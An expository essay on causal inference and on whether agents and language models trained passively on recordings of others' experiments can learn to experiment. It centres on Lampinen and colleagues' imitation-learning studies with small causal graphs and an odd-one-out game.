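# Learning to experiment from recordings of other agents' experiments

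## Background: observing, intervening and watching others intervene

In passive learning, the learner trains on data that other agents produced and has no influence on what the data contain. In active learning, the learner chooses actions and sees their results. A language model learns mostly passively, by predicting text that people have already written. Its users may then want it to act by calling software tools, debugging a program or planning an experiment.

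In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether passive training can prepare a system to run experiments. For example, could someone who had learned only from a textbook on past experiments become a scientist and run new experiments that uncover causes the book never mentioned? The main reason for doubt is that a learner that never acts has only records to learn from, and records of what happened together often don't show what caused what.

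### One correlation, three possible causes

Suppose a machine has two lamps, A and B. Each is on half the time, and over a long recording they match (both on or both off) 82% of the time. Anyone who sees A lit should then put the chance that B is lit at 82%.

At least three wirings produce this recording. Lamp A may drive lamp B, with B copying A 82% of the time, or B may drive A in the same way. Alternatively, a hidden switch C may drive both lamps, with each copying C 90% of the time. The lamps then also match 82% of the time, because they match when both copy correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both err (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A longer recording would not distinguish the wirings, because all three produce the same proportions.

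*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) notes that the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, might affect both. Without further assumptions, observational data (records of a system running without intervention) are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

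An intervention, which is an action that sets a variable's value from outside, can tell them apart. For example, someone reaches into the machine and forces lamp A on, whatever its wiring would have done. Pearl's notation for this is do(A = on). P(B on | A on) is the chance that B is lit when A happens to be lit, while P(B on | do(A = on)) is the chance that B is lit when someone has forced A on. For the two lamps, these probabilities are as follows.

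| Wiring | B on, when A happens to be on | B on, when someone forces A on | A on, when someone forces B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| B drives A | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| C drives both | 82% | 50% | 50% |

If B rises to 82% when the experimenter forces A on, A drives B. If B stays at 50%, the experimenter can force B on and watch A to find out whether B drives A or the switch drives both.

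A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, as in A → B, A ← B, or A ← C → B. An intervention on a variable deletes every arrow that points into it, because the intervention replaces the variable's usual causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the barometer on an espresso machine. Its reading normally indicates the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

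The switch C is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheap one to patients who are nearly well. Even if the two treatments work equally well, the hospital's records will show better results for the cheap one, because a patient's prior health affects both the prescription and the recovery.

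Sometimes a record that includes the confounder is enough. If the recording also shows the state of C, an analyst can compute

P(B on | do(A = on)) = Σ P(B on | A on, C = c) × P(C = c),

where the sum runs over the two states of C. For the third wiring this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the right answer. But a fourth wiring, A → C → B, with 90% copying at each step, would produce exactly the same recording of all three variables. There, forcing A on really does raise B to 82%. The formula is correct only for someone who already knows that C drives A, and the recording does not contain that knowledge.

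### Pearl's argument

Judea Pearl, who pioneered causal graphs, turned this difficulty into a general argument about machine learning in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018). He sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what seeing one thing implies about another, written P(y | x). The second, intervention, concerns what would follow from an action, written P(y | do(x)). The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened had someone acted otherwise, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop cannot tell from its sales data alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers may have faced different conditions when prices rose before.

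Pearl holds that we cannot answer questions about interventions from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data". Deep-learning researchers had objected that their methods do more than fit curves because they guard against overfitting. Pearl replied that any system that optimises a property of the observed data, whatever that property is, without reference to the world outside the data, remains at the level of association.

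Making a neural network larger does not ensure that it finds the true causes. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) defined a class of causal models built from neural networks. They proved that for any causal system with finitely many discrete variables and no loops, some model in the class reproduces the system exactly at all three levels. But for almost every such system (all except a set of measure zero), the class also contains models that match the observational data perfectly and get interventions wrong. Training on observational data therefore gives no reason to end up with the right model, just as the lamp recording gives no reason to prefer one wiring. Xia and colleagues conclude that a learner needs structural assumptions, such as a causal graph supplied in advance, and that even then only some interventional questions can be answered from the data.

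This is the strongest form of the argument, and it is correct given its premise. That premise is about what kind of data the learner has, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about who collected the data.

### Passive is not the same as observational

"Passive" describes how a learner gets its data, while "observational" describes how the data arose. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a drug, so a patient's prior health cannot influence the treatment. The results are interventional data, meaning records of what happened after someone set a variable. They are still interventional when a student reads them ten years later, even though the student is learning passively. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about scientific papers, whose data do not become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. A learner can also collect observational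 data actively, as an astronomer does by choosing where to point a telescope without changing anything about the star.

Pearl names randomised trials as a way to estimate the effects of interventions, and his framework allows results from controlled experiments as an input to causal analysis. His argument rules out answering questions about interventions from observational data without assumptions. A textbook full of experiments is a different sort of input, as is much of the text used to train language models, which includes scientific articles and accounts of how programmers tracked down bugs.

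However, watching someone act does not always supply interventional data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places passively watching other agents at the level of association, alongside watching the environment. For example, each prescription in the doctor's records is an intervention from the doctor's point of view, but a reader who does not know how ill the patients were sees only a misleading correlation between treatment and recovery. A recorded action can safely be treated as an experiment if the reasons for it are in the record or have no bearing on the outcome. Randomisation guarantees the second condition.

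Pearl later narrowed his claim. In an interview after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*), he said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training data made up of text, which can itself contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He compared this to learning about causes from teachers who had never run an experiment and had got their knowledge from books.

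Pearl did not think that such learning went very deep. With enough prompting, ChatGPT had correctly explained to him that a prisoner before a firing squad would still have died if one of the two soldiers had not fired. But he expected that ChatGPT would need prompting from scratch on a problem with the same causal structure and a different subject, such as inoculation, because it had no causal model to fit new knowledge into. He based this on his own exchanges with a 2023 system, and the interview reports no systematic test. The dispute is over whether a reader of experiments can do more than repeat their results.

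### What there is to learn from a recording

Suppose an operator works through thousands of lamp machines. In some, A drives B, and in others, C drives both A and B. The operator wants to light B without touching it. On each machine, the operator forces A on many times and notes how often B lights, does the same with C, and then uses whichever worked. A log records every action and result.

A model could learn from this log by behavioural cloning, which means training it to predict the demonstrator's recorded action at each step, given what came before. The demonstrator is the agent whose actions the log contains, here the operator. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the operator's recorded actions more probable, without the model operating any machine.

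There are three separate things that it might take away:

- *Facts about one causal system*, such as "on machine 407, A drives B".
- *An experimentation strategy*, a rule for choosing interventions that reveal causal structure. The operator's rule is to force A, then C, and to watch B each time.
- *An exploitation strategy*, a rule for using the revealed structure to reach a goal. The operator's rule is to press whichever control raised B.

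The facts don't help on a new machine with unknown wiring, but the two strategies still work there, and the textbook question is about these strategies. A critic can accept that passive learners pick up facts but deny that they learn the strategies. Lampinen and colleagues cite Willig and colleagues, who argue that language models recite causal knowledge already in their training data, and that we shouldn't expect them to generalise from it.

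Pearl's hierarchy does not rule out learning the strategies from recordings. Predicting the operator's next action from the results so far requires only an association, P(next action | history), and the log contains many examples. A model can memorise the opening routine because it is the same every time, but the final choice differs from machine to machine, and a model that does not use the test results will predict it badly. Training therefore favours a model that uses them. Once trained, the model can carry out the tests on a new machine and get the interventional data it needs from its own actions. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the strategy can come from passive training and the causal information from interventions at test time, and they report that imitators trained in this way succeeded on small causal graphs that they had not been trained on.

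A model trained on a log may not learn a strategy, even if the log contains enough information to learn one. It may instead learn a shortcut that fits the recorded machines and fails on new ones. It may also draw the wrong conclusions if the operator had looked at the wiring diagram beforehand and used it to choose actions.

### The blicket task

Much of the evidence comes from a task that psychologists devised for children. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, trace it to work by Gopnik and Sobel in 2000. A learner faces a machine and a few objects, some of which are "blickets". Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket placed on the machine lights it up. Under a conjunctive rule, the machine lights up only when all the blickets are on it together (a pair of them in Kosoy and colleagues' version).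 If A and B are blickets and C is not, the disjunctive machine lights up for every combination except C alone, and the conjunctive machine lights up only for A and B together, with or without C. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule holds.

With four objects there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, count 32 hypotheses. Well-chosen tests cut the number quickly. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) gives an example where the machine stays dark with only A on it and lights up with A and B. In the four-object version, those two results would leave six hypotheses. In four of them the rule is disjunctive, B is a blicket, A is not, and C and D are undecided. In the other two the rule is conjunctive, and the blickets are either B alone or both A and B.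 A good next test is to put B on by itself. If the machine stays dark, the only remaining hypothesis is that A and B are both necessary. If it lights up, five hypotheses remain, and the learner still has to test C and D.

Experimenters can change the blickets and the rule from one machine to the next, so a learner that has only memorised earlier answers will fail on a new machine. They can also give one learner the record of another's tests, and so compare learners who run their own tests with learners who watch.

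## An imitator trained on experiments in small causal graphs

Lampinen and colleagues set out the assumptions under which an agent can learn a strategy for experimenting from recordings. They then tested the idea with a network that had to act on a kind of graph absent from its recordings.

### Test everything first, then act

Suppose an expert works on many systems, each with n variables and its own causal graph. On every system the expert sets each variable in turn and watches the others. The expert then gets a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and acts on what the tests revealed. A recorded episode has this form:

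do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), followed by do(Xᵢ = x), …

The first n actions are the experimentation phase and the rest are the exploitation phase. The experimentation phase is the same for every graph, so a learner that has fitted the recordings can repeat it on a new system. The learner then has the same kind of test results that the expert had at this point, and can use them as the expert did. Pearl's argument doesn't rule this out, because the results are interventional.

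The argument rests on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many variables, and none influences itself through a loop. Such a graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.
- The learner sees the value of every variable and can set any of them. This excludes hidden common causes.
- The effects of several causes add up. On a conjunctive blicket machine they don't, because no single object lights it. Lampinen and colleagues note that the expert would then have to test combinations too. With five variables, testing every pair adds ten combinations.
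- The expert's tests are enough to identify the graph.
- The recordings cover varied graphs, and the learner fits them well.
- The learner can intervene once training is over.

Whether the tests identify the graph depends on how much each test reveals. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that N − 1 experiments are enough for a loop-free graph of N variables (N > 2) with no hidden common causes, if each experiment randomises one variable. They also found that about log₂ N + 1 are enough if each experiment can randomise several variables at once, so ten variables need four experiments instead of nine. Setting every variable once takes N experiments, which is more than enough by their count but not the most efficient method.

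However, Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment reveals the exact statistical dependencies, as an unlimited number of trials would. In Lampinen and colleagues' environment, the learner gets one noisy trial per variable. If an arrow has a weight of 0.1, forcing the cause to 4 moves the effect by 0.4, while noise typically moves it by about 0.7, so one trial will often miss the arrow. The routine reliably finds strong effects, which matter most for choosing a good action, but it is not guaranteed to recover the whole graph.

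Even with perfect tests, the argument only establishes that the learner will have the information it needs, and a trained network might still not use it. Lampinen and colleagues leave it to experiments to settle whether the learner carries out the routine on new graphs and whether it responds correctly to results unlike any in the recordings. The second is harder. If forcing D never affected E in training, a network could predict every recorded action while ignoring D's effect on E, and would then go wrong on a system where D does affect E.

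### A worked example

This invented example uses the rules from Lampinen and colleagues' paper, but with fewer variables and no noise. A affects B with a weight of 1.5, and B affects C with a weight of −1.2. The value of B or C is its cause's value multiplied by the weight, then passed through a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. A value the experimenter sets stays exactly as set. All three variables start at 0, the experimenter can set a variable only to 4 or −4, and the goal is to make C as large as possible.

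| Trial | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A = 4) | 4 | 6 | −1.44 |
| do(B = 4) | 0 | 4 | −0.96 |
| do(C = 4) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

These three trials are enough to work out the graph. Forcing A to 4 moved B to 6, so the weight from A to B is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Forcing B to 4 left A unchanged, so B does not drive A. It moved C to −0.96, which was −4.8 before the leaky ReLU shrank it, so the weight from B to C is −4.8 ÷ 4 = −1.2. That weight also accounts for A's whole effect on C in the first trial, since 6 × −1.2 = −7.2, which the leaky ReLU shrinks to −1.44. A therefore has no separate arrow to C. Forcing C changed neither A nor B, so C drives neither of them.

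Leaving direct settings of C aside, three ways of choosing the next action lead to very different results.

| Rule | Action | Resulting C |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the trial that gave the highest C | do(B = 4) | −0.96 |
| Take the trial that changed C most, and reverse its sign if C fell | do(A = −4) | 1.44 |
| Calculate the result of every option from the graph | do(B = −4) | 4.8 |

Reversing the A trial gives a disappointing result because the leaky ReLU acts on both B and C. Setting A to −4 would bring B to −6, but the leaky ReLU would shrink that to −1.2, so C would reach only 1.44. Someone who knew that the leaky ReLU had shrunk C in the first trial, but not that A affects C through B, would expect C to reach 7.2 and would also set A to −4. Setting C directly to 4 would beat both simple rules but fall short of 4.8.

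### Training on graphs in which D never affects E

Lampinen and colleagues used five variables, A to E. Each episode has a new graph. The environment puts the variables in a random order, makes the first few independent, and gives each of the others one or two causes from earlier in the order, with weights between −2 and 2. It also draws a noise level for each variable. On each trial the agent sets one of the five variables to 4 or −4 and sees all the values before and after. In slides for a July 2023 talk, Lampinen and colleagues gave the phase lengths as five experimentation trials and two exploitation trials. The goal appears only in the exploitation phase.

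The expert starts its experiments at a random variable and goes through the rest in order, returning to the start of the list after the end. Each time, it chooses 4 or −4 at random. A learner therefore can't predict the starting point or the signs, but after the first trial it can predict which variable comes next. In the exploitation phase, the expert takes the best action for the goal.

The learner was a Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a memory of earlier parts of a sequence, with simple input and output layers. It trained by behavioural cloning alone, without rewards. Lampinen and colleagues generated enough recordings to train it without repeating an episode. They periodically measured its progress by letting it act on live graphs.

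The training recordings covered 1,277 graph structures, each with endlessly varying weights. D never influenced E in these graphs, even indirectly, though the two could still correlate through a confounder. In the test graphs, D was the main influence on E. The environment gave all the weights along the path from D to E absolute values above 1, and the weights of competing causes absolute values below 1. Otherwise, the agent could do just as well by setting E to 4 directly.

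The test had two versions. In one, forcing D was the best way to raise E. In the other, D lay on the path from the best target to E, so forcing one of D's own causes might work better. Lampinen and colleagues think the first version is probably harder, because no training episode included a case where forcing D affected E.

Each variable had its own fixed place in the network's input and its own pair of actions, so what the network learned about forcing B to raise E did not automatically carry over to D. However, the recordings did include graphs in which D affected other variables and graphs in which other variables affected E. The test required the network to combine a familiar cause with a familiar effect that it had never seen linked.

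Lampinen and colleagues' chart of rewards shows that the imitator came close to the best possible reward on the training graphs and in both versions of the test, averaged over five training runs. Imitation did better here than earlier work had suggested it would. Kosoy and colleagues had found that behavioural cloning did poorly on the blicket task, and previous successes at learning causal experimentation had come from agents that acted during training.

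### Could a simpler rule explain the rewards?

A high reward doesn't prove that the agent works out the consequences of its actions from the graph. Lampinen and colleagues therefore compared its exploitation choices with the expert's and with four simpler rules:

- *Value* repeats the experiment that gave the goal variable its highest value.
- *Change* takes the experiment that changed the goal variable most, and reverses the sign if the change was downward.
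- *Total correlation* fits a separate regression of the goal variable on each other variable, and acts on the one with the steepest slope.
- *Partial correlation* fits one regression on all the other variables together, and again acts on the steepest slope.

Following these rules often leads to the same action the expert would take, which is why they can earn any reward. But the agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of the rules, in training and in both versions of the test.

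The leaky ReLU matters in this comparison. Without it, in the worked example, forcing A to 4 would take C to −7.2, and forcing it to −4 would take C to 7.2, the best result available. In a linear system without noise, reversing a trial reverses its effect exactly, so the *change* rule always finds the best action among those tested. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the nonlinearity, the simple rules came closer to the expert. The agent still matched the expert better than the rules did, perhaps because it combined evidence from several noisy trials, while *change* relies on one.

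The comparison shows that none of these four rules fully explains what the agent does, but a more complex rule that still falls short of full planning might. Lampinen and colleagues' evidence is that the agent acts much as someone who knew the graph would. They did not train it to output a graph, and they did not look for one inside the network.

Nobody checked the graph itself, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CausaLab* that a model can predict well without identifying the correct graph. They gave language models a simulated laboratory in which a hidden causal system determines the properties of crystals. A model receives earlier measurements and may alter some properties of one crystal. It must then predict the resonance frequency of another crystal under the same laws and state which causal arrows exist. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted 92% of frequencies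 correctly from the earlier measurements alone, but its F1 score for the arrows was only 0.471, where 1 means it found every arrow and invented none. When it could also intervene, its arrow score rose to 0.80 while its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

This is less of a worry for the imitator than it may seem. A model can predict the second crystal's frequency from associations alone, because the crystal's other properties are visible and nobody changes them. But the imitator has to choose an intervention, and associations are a poor guide to that choice. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by removing the experiments.

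### Removing the experiments

In this variation, agents could not intervene before they received the goal, either in training or at test. Some went straight to the exploitation phase, while others first watched the system run. The agents that watched did better than those that didn't, but both groups did much worse than agents that could experiment, even on graphs of the kind they had trained on.

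The result fits the original argument, since the agent still needed test results from the current graph. It also makes it unlikely that the agent in the main experiment had only memorised which variables tend to be good targets, because agents in this variation could have memorised the same thing.

### Fewer kinds of graph in the recordings

Lampinen and colleagues next made the recordings less varied and kept the tests the same. In one version, neither A nor D could influence C or E, which left 428 graph structures. The agent still generalised to some extent, but less well than before. In another, none of A, D and E could influence B, C or E, which left 195 structures. The agent generalised poorly, and the charts show signs of overfitting as training went on, meaning that the agent was adapting to the graphs in the recordings at the expense of new ones.

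The weights in each of these structures already varied endlessly, so the agent needed recordings of different causal structures rather than more episodes with the same ones. An agent might therefore learn less about experimentation from a large archive of experiments on near-identical systems than from a smaller, more varied one.

It's unclear whether the number of structures or their content caused the failure. With 1,277 structures, D could influence A, B or C. With 428 it could influence only A or B, and with 195 only A. So the agent saw fewer cases of D acting as a cause, as well as fewer graphs overall. Separating the two explanations would take a set of about 195 graphs in which D still affects several variables, which Lampinen and colleagues did not report.

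### Systems that follow different laws

Two more tests changed how causes combine. In the main experiment, a leaky ReLU is applied to each variable after its causes have been added up. When the test graphs also applied a leaky ReLU along each arrow, the agent did almost as well as before. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the original leaky ReLU may have masked most of the effect of the added ones.

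Going from linear training graphs to nonlinear test graphs was a bigger change. Performance fell, but the agent still earned over 75% of the best possible reward.

The worked example suggests that such an agent could run sound experiments but interpret them with a law that no longer holds. A learner that had only seen linear systems would assume that reversing the sign of an intervention reverses the sign of its effect. Forcing A to 4 gave C = −1.44 and forcing B to 4 gave C = −0.96, so it would expect do(A = −4) to give 1.44 and do(B = −4) to give 0.96. It would choose A and get 1.44, when B would have given 4.8.

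*Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024) reports a related limit for networks that infer which of two variables causes the other. Because they work from observational data, they can succeed only if their training data encode suitable assumptions about how causes produce effects. Training on a mixture of different causal models made them generalise better. An imitator that can experiment depends less on such assumptions, because an intervention reveals which way an arrow points. It still needs some knowledge of the law relating the variables to predict the result of an untried action, such as setting a variable to −4 after testing only 4.

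### Experimenting only where it might matter

Testing every variable becomes impractical in large systems, and human scientists use what they already know to decide what to test. Lampinen and colleagues built a simple version of this with ten variables. In each episode, only five mattered and the other five were independent of everything. A cue told the agent which five were relevant, and the expert tested only those.

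There are 252 ways to choose five variables out of ten. The recordings omitted some of these sets and, as in the main experiment, certain causal links. In the test, the agent got an unfamiliar set with unfamiliar links. Lampinen and colleagues counted its experiments as correct only if it tested each relevant variable once and no irrelevant ones. The agent quickly learned to do this, then used the results to earn high rewards, and again matched the expert more closely than the simpler rules.

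The correlation rules did especially badly in this version. With five irrelevant variables and only a handful of observations, at least one irrelevant variable is likely to correlate with the goal by chance. Irrelevant variables also tend to vary less, which makes their regression slopes steeper for the same correlation. The rules therefore often picked an irrelevant variable, which explains part of the agent's margin over them.

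The agent chooses its tests based on the cue and would run the same ones however the first few turned out, although Lampinen and colleagues call this adaptive experimentation. The cue also fully specifies what to test, whereas a scientist's background knowledge is usually incomplete and sometimes wrong.

### Did the expert know more than its tests revealed?

If the expert used information that its tests couldn't provide, the learner was imitating choices it had no way of working out. Lampinen and colleagues describe the expert inconsistently. They write in the main text that it plans "using the inferred causal structure", but in the appendix only that it "takes the optimal action". An expert that inferred the graph from five noisy trials would sometimes get it wrong, unlike one with access to the simulator's true graph and weights.

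The expert probably used the true graph. The appendix describes the regressions behind the correlation rules but no method the expert could have used to infer a graph from noisy trials.

Suppose B and D both drive E, with weights of 1.5 and 1.6. Forcing B to 4 raises E to 6.0 on average, and forcing D to the same value raises it to 6.4. With typical noise, comparing one trial of each would wrongly rank B above D about a third of the time. The learner would therefore sometimes have to guess, while an expert that could see the weights would choose D every time.

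In this environment the guess loses little reward. When two options are hard to tell apart, choosing the worse one lowers the reward only slightly, and when one option is much better, the learner can usually tell from the trials. The test graphs also have strong weights along the path to E. An expert working from the true graph and one working from its own tests would therefore mostly make the same choices, and the near-optimal rewards don't depend on which one produced the recordings. The difference would matter much more if the expert knew something important that the learner could not test. The learner might then also mistake its own guesses for evidence of what the expert knew.

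### Letting results decide the next experiment

The expert in the graph experiments follows a fixed routine, whatever it finds. This is less wasteful than it sounds because, as Eberhardt and colleagues point out, no adaptive strategy can improve on N − 1 experiments in the worst case if experimenters can randomise only one variable at a time. But the worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables is directly linked. In sparser graphs, early results can make later tests unnecessary, and a good experimenter would skip them.

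Imitators can learn to respond to results in at least one kind of experiment. Li and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters*, considered trials that compare two treatments, such as a drug and a placebo. Participants arrive one at a time, and the experimenter sets each one's chance of getting the drug. The aim is to estimate the drug's average effect as precisely as possible. The best policy, called Neyman allocation, puts more participants where outcomes vary more:

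chance of getting the drug = σ₁ / (σ₀ + σ₁),

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of outcomes with the drug and σ₀ is the standard deviation without it, among participants with the same characteristics. If σ₁ is 2 and σ₀ is 1, two-thirds of them should get the drug.

Nobody knows these standard deviations at the start, so Li and Simchi-Levi's expert estimates them from the results so far and adjusts the chances of each treatment as the trial goes on. Li and Simchi-Levi trained transformers to imitate this expert and proved that, with enough recorded trials, the imitator's choices approach the expert's. In simulations, the transformer reproduced even the small step-by-step fluctuations in the expert's allocations, and its estimates were more precise than those from giving everyone an equal chance of each treatment.

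This expert uses only the record of the trial, so an imitator with the same record has all the information it needs to copy the expert's choices. An expert that knew the true standard deviations would use the ideal allocation from the first participant onward, and no learner could work out that allocation from an empty record.

In Li and Simchi-Levi's setup, the drug is already known to be the possible cause and the participant's outcome the effect. Their imitator adapts how often to give the drug, whereas an experimenter facing an unknown causal graph has to decide which variable to test next. In *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025), a transformer learns to make that decision based on the interventions and outcomes so far. But it is an active learner, because it trains on simulated interventions that it chose itself. The paper shows that a network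 can learn such a policy, but does not establish whether another network could learn it from recordings alone.

An agent that chooses its own experiments can stop too early, while an imitator that has learned to test every variable does not have to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues found that their language models left about half of the permitted interventions unused in both successful and failed runs. In the failed runs, the models ended with hypotheses that contradicted their own data. Adding a single step that made the models check a hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

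Ready-made experiments did not solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a recorded chain of interventions instead of letting it choose its own, its accuracy on four-variable systems rose to 90%, but it recovered the arrows less well. These language models were not trained on the laboratory task by imitation, so their failures are not direct evidence against Lampinen and colleagues' method. They do suggest that an experimenter's skill includes knowing when the evidence is sufficient, which an agent doesn't need to learn when it follows a routine of fixed length.

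### Small graphs and unlimited expert recordings

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that real causal systems are often far more complex than a loop-free graph of five or ten variables. Their agent also has exactly as many inputs and actions as the variables in its environment require, so it could not handle a system with one more variable.

The tests themselves can still work when the system contains loops. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012) gives a condition for identifying linear systems that may contain loops and hidden variables. For every ordered pair of variables X and Y, some experiment must set X while leaving Y free to respond. This is enough under one further assumption about the system. Setting each variable on its own meets the condition, so the expert's routine could in principle supply the necessary information, given enough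 trials of each experiment. It is an open question whether an imitator would learn to use that information.

Larger systems bring additional difficulties when the agent has to plan its experiments. In Yang and colleagues' laboratory, GPT-5.2-high was the most accurate model at every size, but its accuracy fell to 64% on systems with seven variables.

The recordings were also unusually good. Their number was unlimited, every episode included a complete set of experiments, and the expert's final choice was always at or near the best available. The experiments with 428 and 195 structures tested the effect of limited variety, but none tested a small number of recordings or a careless expert. In the slides for their talk, Lampinen and colleagues listed noisier data as future work.

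The short episodes may also have helped. In an interview with the Causal Bandits Podcast, recorded in December 2023, Lampinen described a familiar weakness of imitation. When a passively trained system starts to act, its mistakes can lead it into situations absent from its training data, where it makes more mistakes. These mistakes have little time to build up over seven trials. They would have much more time in a long research project, which would also seldom follow a schedule as regular as one test per variable.

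Lampinen also distinguished his recordings from the text that language models learn from, which probably contains many more correlations and only occasional interventions. He expected models trained on that text to pick up a mixture of strategies, with relatively few causal ones, and thought their typical behaviour might be closer to repeating causal facts than to experimenting. The graph experiment shows that a network can learn to test and then act when every recording demonstrates it, but not how rare such demonstrations can become before the network learns something else.

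## Explanations in the training data: the odd-one-out experiments

The agent in the graph experiments received every variable as a number and could set each one directly. Lampinen and colleagues also trained imitators on a harder game, in which the agent sees only a picture of a room and must compare the objects in it to find out what earns a reward. The recordings included sentences explaining the outcomes, as written accounts of experiments often do.

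The game comes from *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, in which Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents actively, by reinforcement learning. Their results show how much explanations help when agents learn from their own rewards and have no expert to copy.

### Three experiments and a final choice

The room contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward by picking up an object that is the odd one out in one particular dimension, such as the only triangle among squares if the dimension is shape. The rewarded dimension changes from one episode to the next, and the agent can't tell from the picture which one it is.

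The first three trials of an episode are for experiments. Each goes as follows:

1. The agent walks up to an object and uses a "magic wand" to change its colour, shape or texture. The wand works once per trial.
2. The agent picks up an object that the change has made unique.
3. The agent sees whether it gets a reward. If it does, the dimension it changed is the one that matters.

In the fourth trial the wand no longer works. The objects might then look like this:

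| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | square | solid |
| 2 | purple | triangle | solid |
| 3 | purple | square | striped |
| 4 | purple | square | solid |

The right choice is object 1 if colour matters, object 2 if shape matters and object 3 if texture matters. Object 4 is always wrong. An agent that picked one of the four objects at random would be right 25% of the time.

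Some experiments take more thought than others. In an easy test of colour, all four objects start the same colour, so the agent changes one and picks it up. In a hard test, the colours come in pairs, such as two red objects and two blue ones. When the agent uses the wand to turn a red object blue, the other red object becomes the odd one out. The agent must then pick up an object it hasn't touched, and picking up the one it changed always fails.

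Lampinen and colleagues wrote the expert's rules by hand. The expert tests colour, then shape, then texture, but once a test earns a reward, it keeps to that dimension for the rest of the episode. Its next action therefore depends on its earlier results, whereas the graph expert follows a fixed routine. The expert learns the hidden dimension from the rewards, so an imitator that sees the same pictures and rewards has all the information the expert uses to choose. Two tests would be enough, because if colour and shape both fail, only texture is left.

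### Predicting the explanation

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues define an explanation as text that links the situation and the agent's behaviour to the structure of the task. "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" would count, but a remark that the oven is silver would not, unless its colour mattered to the task.

The game produces such sentences automatically during training. When the agent stands next to an object, the sentence describes the object's features. After the agent picks up an object, the sentence explains the result, for example "correct, the latent feature is shape, and this object is uniquely square".

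The imitator never reads these sentences. Instead, it has to predict them, using a second output that draws on the same memory as the output for actions. Training minimises the sum

total loss = action loss + 0.1 × explanation loss.

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what the recording contains. If the network gave the expert's action a probability of 0.5, the loss for that step is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The explanation loss is calculated the same way from the words of the explanation, and is called an auxiliary loss because predicting them is a secondary target. Lampinen and colleagues set its weight to 0.1 to bring it closer to the size of the action loss, and found that a smaller weight made learning slightly worse. After training, the agent can play without explanations.

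Predicting an explanation can improve an agent's choice of actions, probably because the explanation is hard to predict without the information the agent needs for its final choice. In *Tell me why!*, even the explanation after a failed experiment identified the dimension that mattered, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares".

Suppose that texture matters and the agent has just tested colour without success. From that result alone, the sentence could contain either "shape" or "texture", so the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5. The agent then tests shape, and that fails too. A network that remembers both results can predict "texture" with certainty, which brings the loss on that word to zero. A network that has forgotten the first result can do no better than give "colour" and "texture" 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. Training on the sentences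 therefore pushes the network to remember its results and rule out dimensions, which it also needs to do to get the fourth trial right.

Several findings in *Tell me why!* fit this account. The agents learned to predict explanations long before they mastered the basic version of the game, in which they only had to find the odd one out. In hard experiments with the wand, the agents learned nothing from descriptions of the objects alone. They learned something from explanations of the rewards alone, and they learned the most from both together.

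Lampinen, Roy and colleagues also tried giving the agent the explanations as input, which worked no better than giving it no explanations. When the agent both received the explanations and had to predict them, it learned less than when it only predicted them, presumably because it could copy the input without working anything out.

### New combinations and harder experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested the imitators on two kinds of unfamiliar episode. For the simpler test, they held back a random 20% of the possible feature combinations from the recordings, so that the agent met objects it had never seen. It did as well with these as with familiar objects. The researchers did not find this very surprising, but it shows that the agent had not just memorised which objects earn rewards.

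The other test concerned the difficulty of the experiments. In the recordings, between zero and two of the three dimensions started in the hard arrangement, with features in pairs, whereas all three did in the test. The agent coped with this as well, but its recordings had already shown how to carry out a hard experiment. It therefore had to use a familiar technique in a room where no experiment was easy, rather than come up with a new one.

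Agents that did not have to predict explanations performed significantly worse in both tests and on the kinds of episode they had trained on. Lampinen and colleagues report these results as learning curves averaged over three training runs per condition, without exact figures.

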